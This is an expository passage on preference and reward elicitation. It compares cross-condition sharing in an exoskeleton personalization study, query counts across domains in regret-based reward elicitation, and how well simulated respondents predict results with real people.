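Sharing can also take place between conditions for the same person. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, asked whether someone's preferences at one walking speed help to predict their preferences at another. Six healthy adults wore ankle exoskeletons at three speeds and tried 101 patterns of assistance at each. Six wore an elbow exoskeleton in five conditions that combined different loads with different amounts of tiring exercise beforehand. In each elbow condition, they tried 25 patterns and then repeated the first, for a total of 26 trials. Three of the nine participants took part in both studies. After each trial, participants rated the pattern as unacceptable, ambiguous or acceptable and compared it with the previous one.

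Baek and colleagues first fitted a separate reference model to all of a person's answers in each condition. On average, these reference models were more alike for similar conditions than for distant ones. The researchers then tested three kinds of model with only five trials per condition and measured how well the results correlated with the reference models.

| Model, with five trials per condition | Ankle | Elbow |
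|---|---|---|
| Shares answers between similar conditions | 0.720 | 0.526 |
| Learns each condition separately | 0.644 | 0.476 |
| Ignores the differences between conditions | 0.644 | 0.392 |

Separate learning would have needed about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow to match the sharing model. Reducing the number of trials is useful when each one means more walking or lifting. Sharing helped most when there were few answers. With 20 trials per condition, its advantage had almost disappeared for the ankle, and it did slightly worse than separate learning for the elbow.

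Part of that reversal comes from the reference, which is another model's estimate, fitted separately for each condition. The elbow reference is based on 26 trials, so separate learning was bound to approach it after using 20 of them. Predicting answers that the models had not seen is a fairer test, and on it the sharing model stayed ahead of separate learning in both studies, though by a small margin. In the elbow study with five trials, the model that ignored the conditions predicted best.

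Sharing information across conditions can do harm when preferences change abruptly between them. In simulations where each condition had unrelated preferences, a model that shared information did worse than separate learning. When related and unrelated preferences contributed equally, the sharing model recommended better settings than separate learning but described the full range of preferences no better. This is possible because a model can recommend well without being accurate about settings that nobody would choose.

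Baek and colleagues worked with recorded answers, so their sharing model never adjusted a device while someone was wearing it. They cite earlier work that used experienced wearers' histories to find new wearers' settings faster, and suggest combining the two kinds of sharing. For the handwashing device, a caregiver's answers about the morning wash would probably help with the evening wash, but a resident who tolerates five prompts when rested may not tolerate them when tired.

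### Comparing question counts across domains

Published results are only worth reusing if a method that performs well in one domain tends to perform well in another. Regan and Boutilier took a step towards testing this in 2011 by evaluating their heuristics and robust planning algorithms for additive rewards in both autonomic computing and assistive technology. The same methods can therefore handle both kinds of problem. This doesn't settle whether a given number of questions achieves as much in one as in the other, and readers could be misled if they tried to answer that using the numbers from the pair's other experiments.

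*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* reports under 2 questions per state-action pair for random MDPs and under 0.25 for the servers. For the prompting device, Regan and Boutilier report about 5 questions per reward parameter. Because these figures have different denominators, comparing them directly could wrongly suggest that the servers are twenty times easier than the prompting device. The table shows all three experiments on both scales.

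| | Random MDPs | Servers | Prompting device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | under 100 | about 200 | about 60 |
| State-action pairs | 50 | 900 | 3,012 |
| Queries per pair | under 2 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Separate reward values | 50 | 24 | 12 |
| Queries per separate value | under 2 | about 8 | 5 |

The prompting device needed the fewest questions per pair, and the random MDPs needed the most. Per separate value, the random MDPs needed the fewest and the servers the most. The order almost reverses, although the total number of questions in each domain is the same.

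The number of pairs depends on how finely the designer describes the world. Adding the towel's colour to the state, with two possible colours, doubles the number of pairs. The caregiver still has one p and one c, so a planner that uses this fact asks the same questions, and its number of questions per pair halves. In the random MDPs, every pair has an independent reward, so the two scales agree.

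Counting separate values is a better measure, but it also has complications. The 24 server values leave out the costs of moving resources. Each query in the server experiment was about the reward for a whole state-action pair, which combines the utilities of both servers with a moving cost, so several answers may be needed to determine one utility. Questions about single utilities might have reduced the figure of 8 considerably.

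Some of the values may not affect the decision. *Preferences and Utility*, from an online textbook on artificial intelligence, points out that the terms of an additive utility are not unique, because adding a constant to one term and subtracting it from another leaves the total unchanged. Some values in the server model are also redundant because demand changes on its own. Adding a constant to a server's utility for every quantity of resource at a given demand level therefore affects all policies equally. There is one such constant for each of the six combinations of server and demand level, which leaves 18 values that can affect the decision. The server experiment needed about 11 queries for each of these values.

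The experiments also used different stopping points and slightly different rules for choosing questions. The random-MDP planner continued until max regret was zero, while the server planner used an approximation that can underestimate regret. Isolating the effect of the domain would require using the same planner, type of question and stopping point in both domains, and reporting both the total number of questions and the number of values that can affect the decision.

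Early questions helped far more than late ones in both the random MDPs and the prompting device domain. In the random MDPs, true regret was close to zero before half of the questions had been asked. With the prompting device, about 12 of the 60 questions removed four fifths of the regret bound. This pattern seems likely to hold in other domains where a few rewards separate good policies from bad ones, though both results depend on respondents who never make a mistake.

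### What a simulated respondent predicts

Simulated respondents that always answer correctly make elicitation look easier than it is, so researchers build in errors. B-Pref, a 2021 benchmark by Lee, Smith, Dragan and Abbeel, includes simulated teachers that sometimes give the wrong answer, skip a question, call two options equal, or give more weight to the end of a clip than to its beginning. A method that fails with all of these teachers is unlikely to work with people. A method that succeeds may still fail with people, because they may make other errors.

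It is important to simulate people confusing immediate reward with long-term value. In policy B, two prompts raise the chance of completion by 0.25, so each prompt brings a later benefit of about 1.25. Suppose a caregiver's true penalty for a prompt, p, is 1.4, but they subtract this benefit whenever they are asked about the penalty, and so answer every bound query as if p were 0.15. Their answers are consistent with one another, but the device calculates that B is worth 7.7 when it is really worth 5.2. Since A is worth 5.5, the true regret from choosing B is only 0.3.

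The same error causes far more regret when the planner applies the reward to another device. The planner would value the new device with five prompts at 8.25 and choose it, but its true value to this caregiver is 2, so the true regret is 3.5. A researcher could program a respondent like this in a few lines of code, but testing it only on the original device would make the confusion seem nearly harmless.

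In studies that question both simulated respondents and people, the results from simulation only sometimes carry over to people. In the heart transplant study, the simulation predicted the average number of questions well. In the study of the coffee-carrying robot, telling respondents which feature to concentrate on soon became a disadvantage in simulation but improved the results with people.

The exoskeleton study by Baek and colleagues offers a third comparison. With smoothly varying preferences and five trials per condition, sharing answers improved the correlation by 0.170 in simulation. The improvement with people was less than half as large, at 0.076 for the ankle and 0.050 for the elbow. In simulation, the sharing model also did better than the model that ignores conditions at every level of similarity, but with people, which model did better depended on the joint and the measure.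 The two sets of correlations are not strictly comparable, because the simulation used the true preferences as its reference and the human study had to use estimates.

Participants' preferences may also have changed with experience, whereas the simulated wearers' preferences stayed fixed. Baek and colleagues suspect that strong assistance at a bad moment in the stride put some participants off strong assistance in later trials. Even the human answers were more consistent than everyday answers would be, because when a participant preferred a pattern that they had rated lower, the researchers had them answer again until the rating and the comparison agreed, and kept only the final answers.

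On this evidence, simulated respondents can reveal which methods need far too many questions or take too long to compute the next one, but they are unreliable for choosing between methods with similar scores or for promising a clinic that setup will take twelve questions.

Recorded human answers are a middle option. Baek and colleagues compared their models on identical recordings, so differences in how people answered could not favour one model over another. But a recording contains answers only to the questions that someone asked. The ankle study covered 101 of 775 possible patterns at each speed. If a new method required comparing two of the others, the recording would have no answer, so a rule for choosing questions still has to be tested on someone wearing the device.
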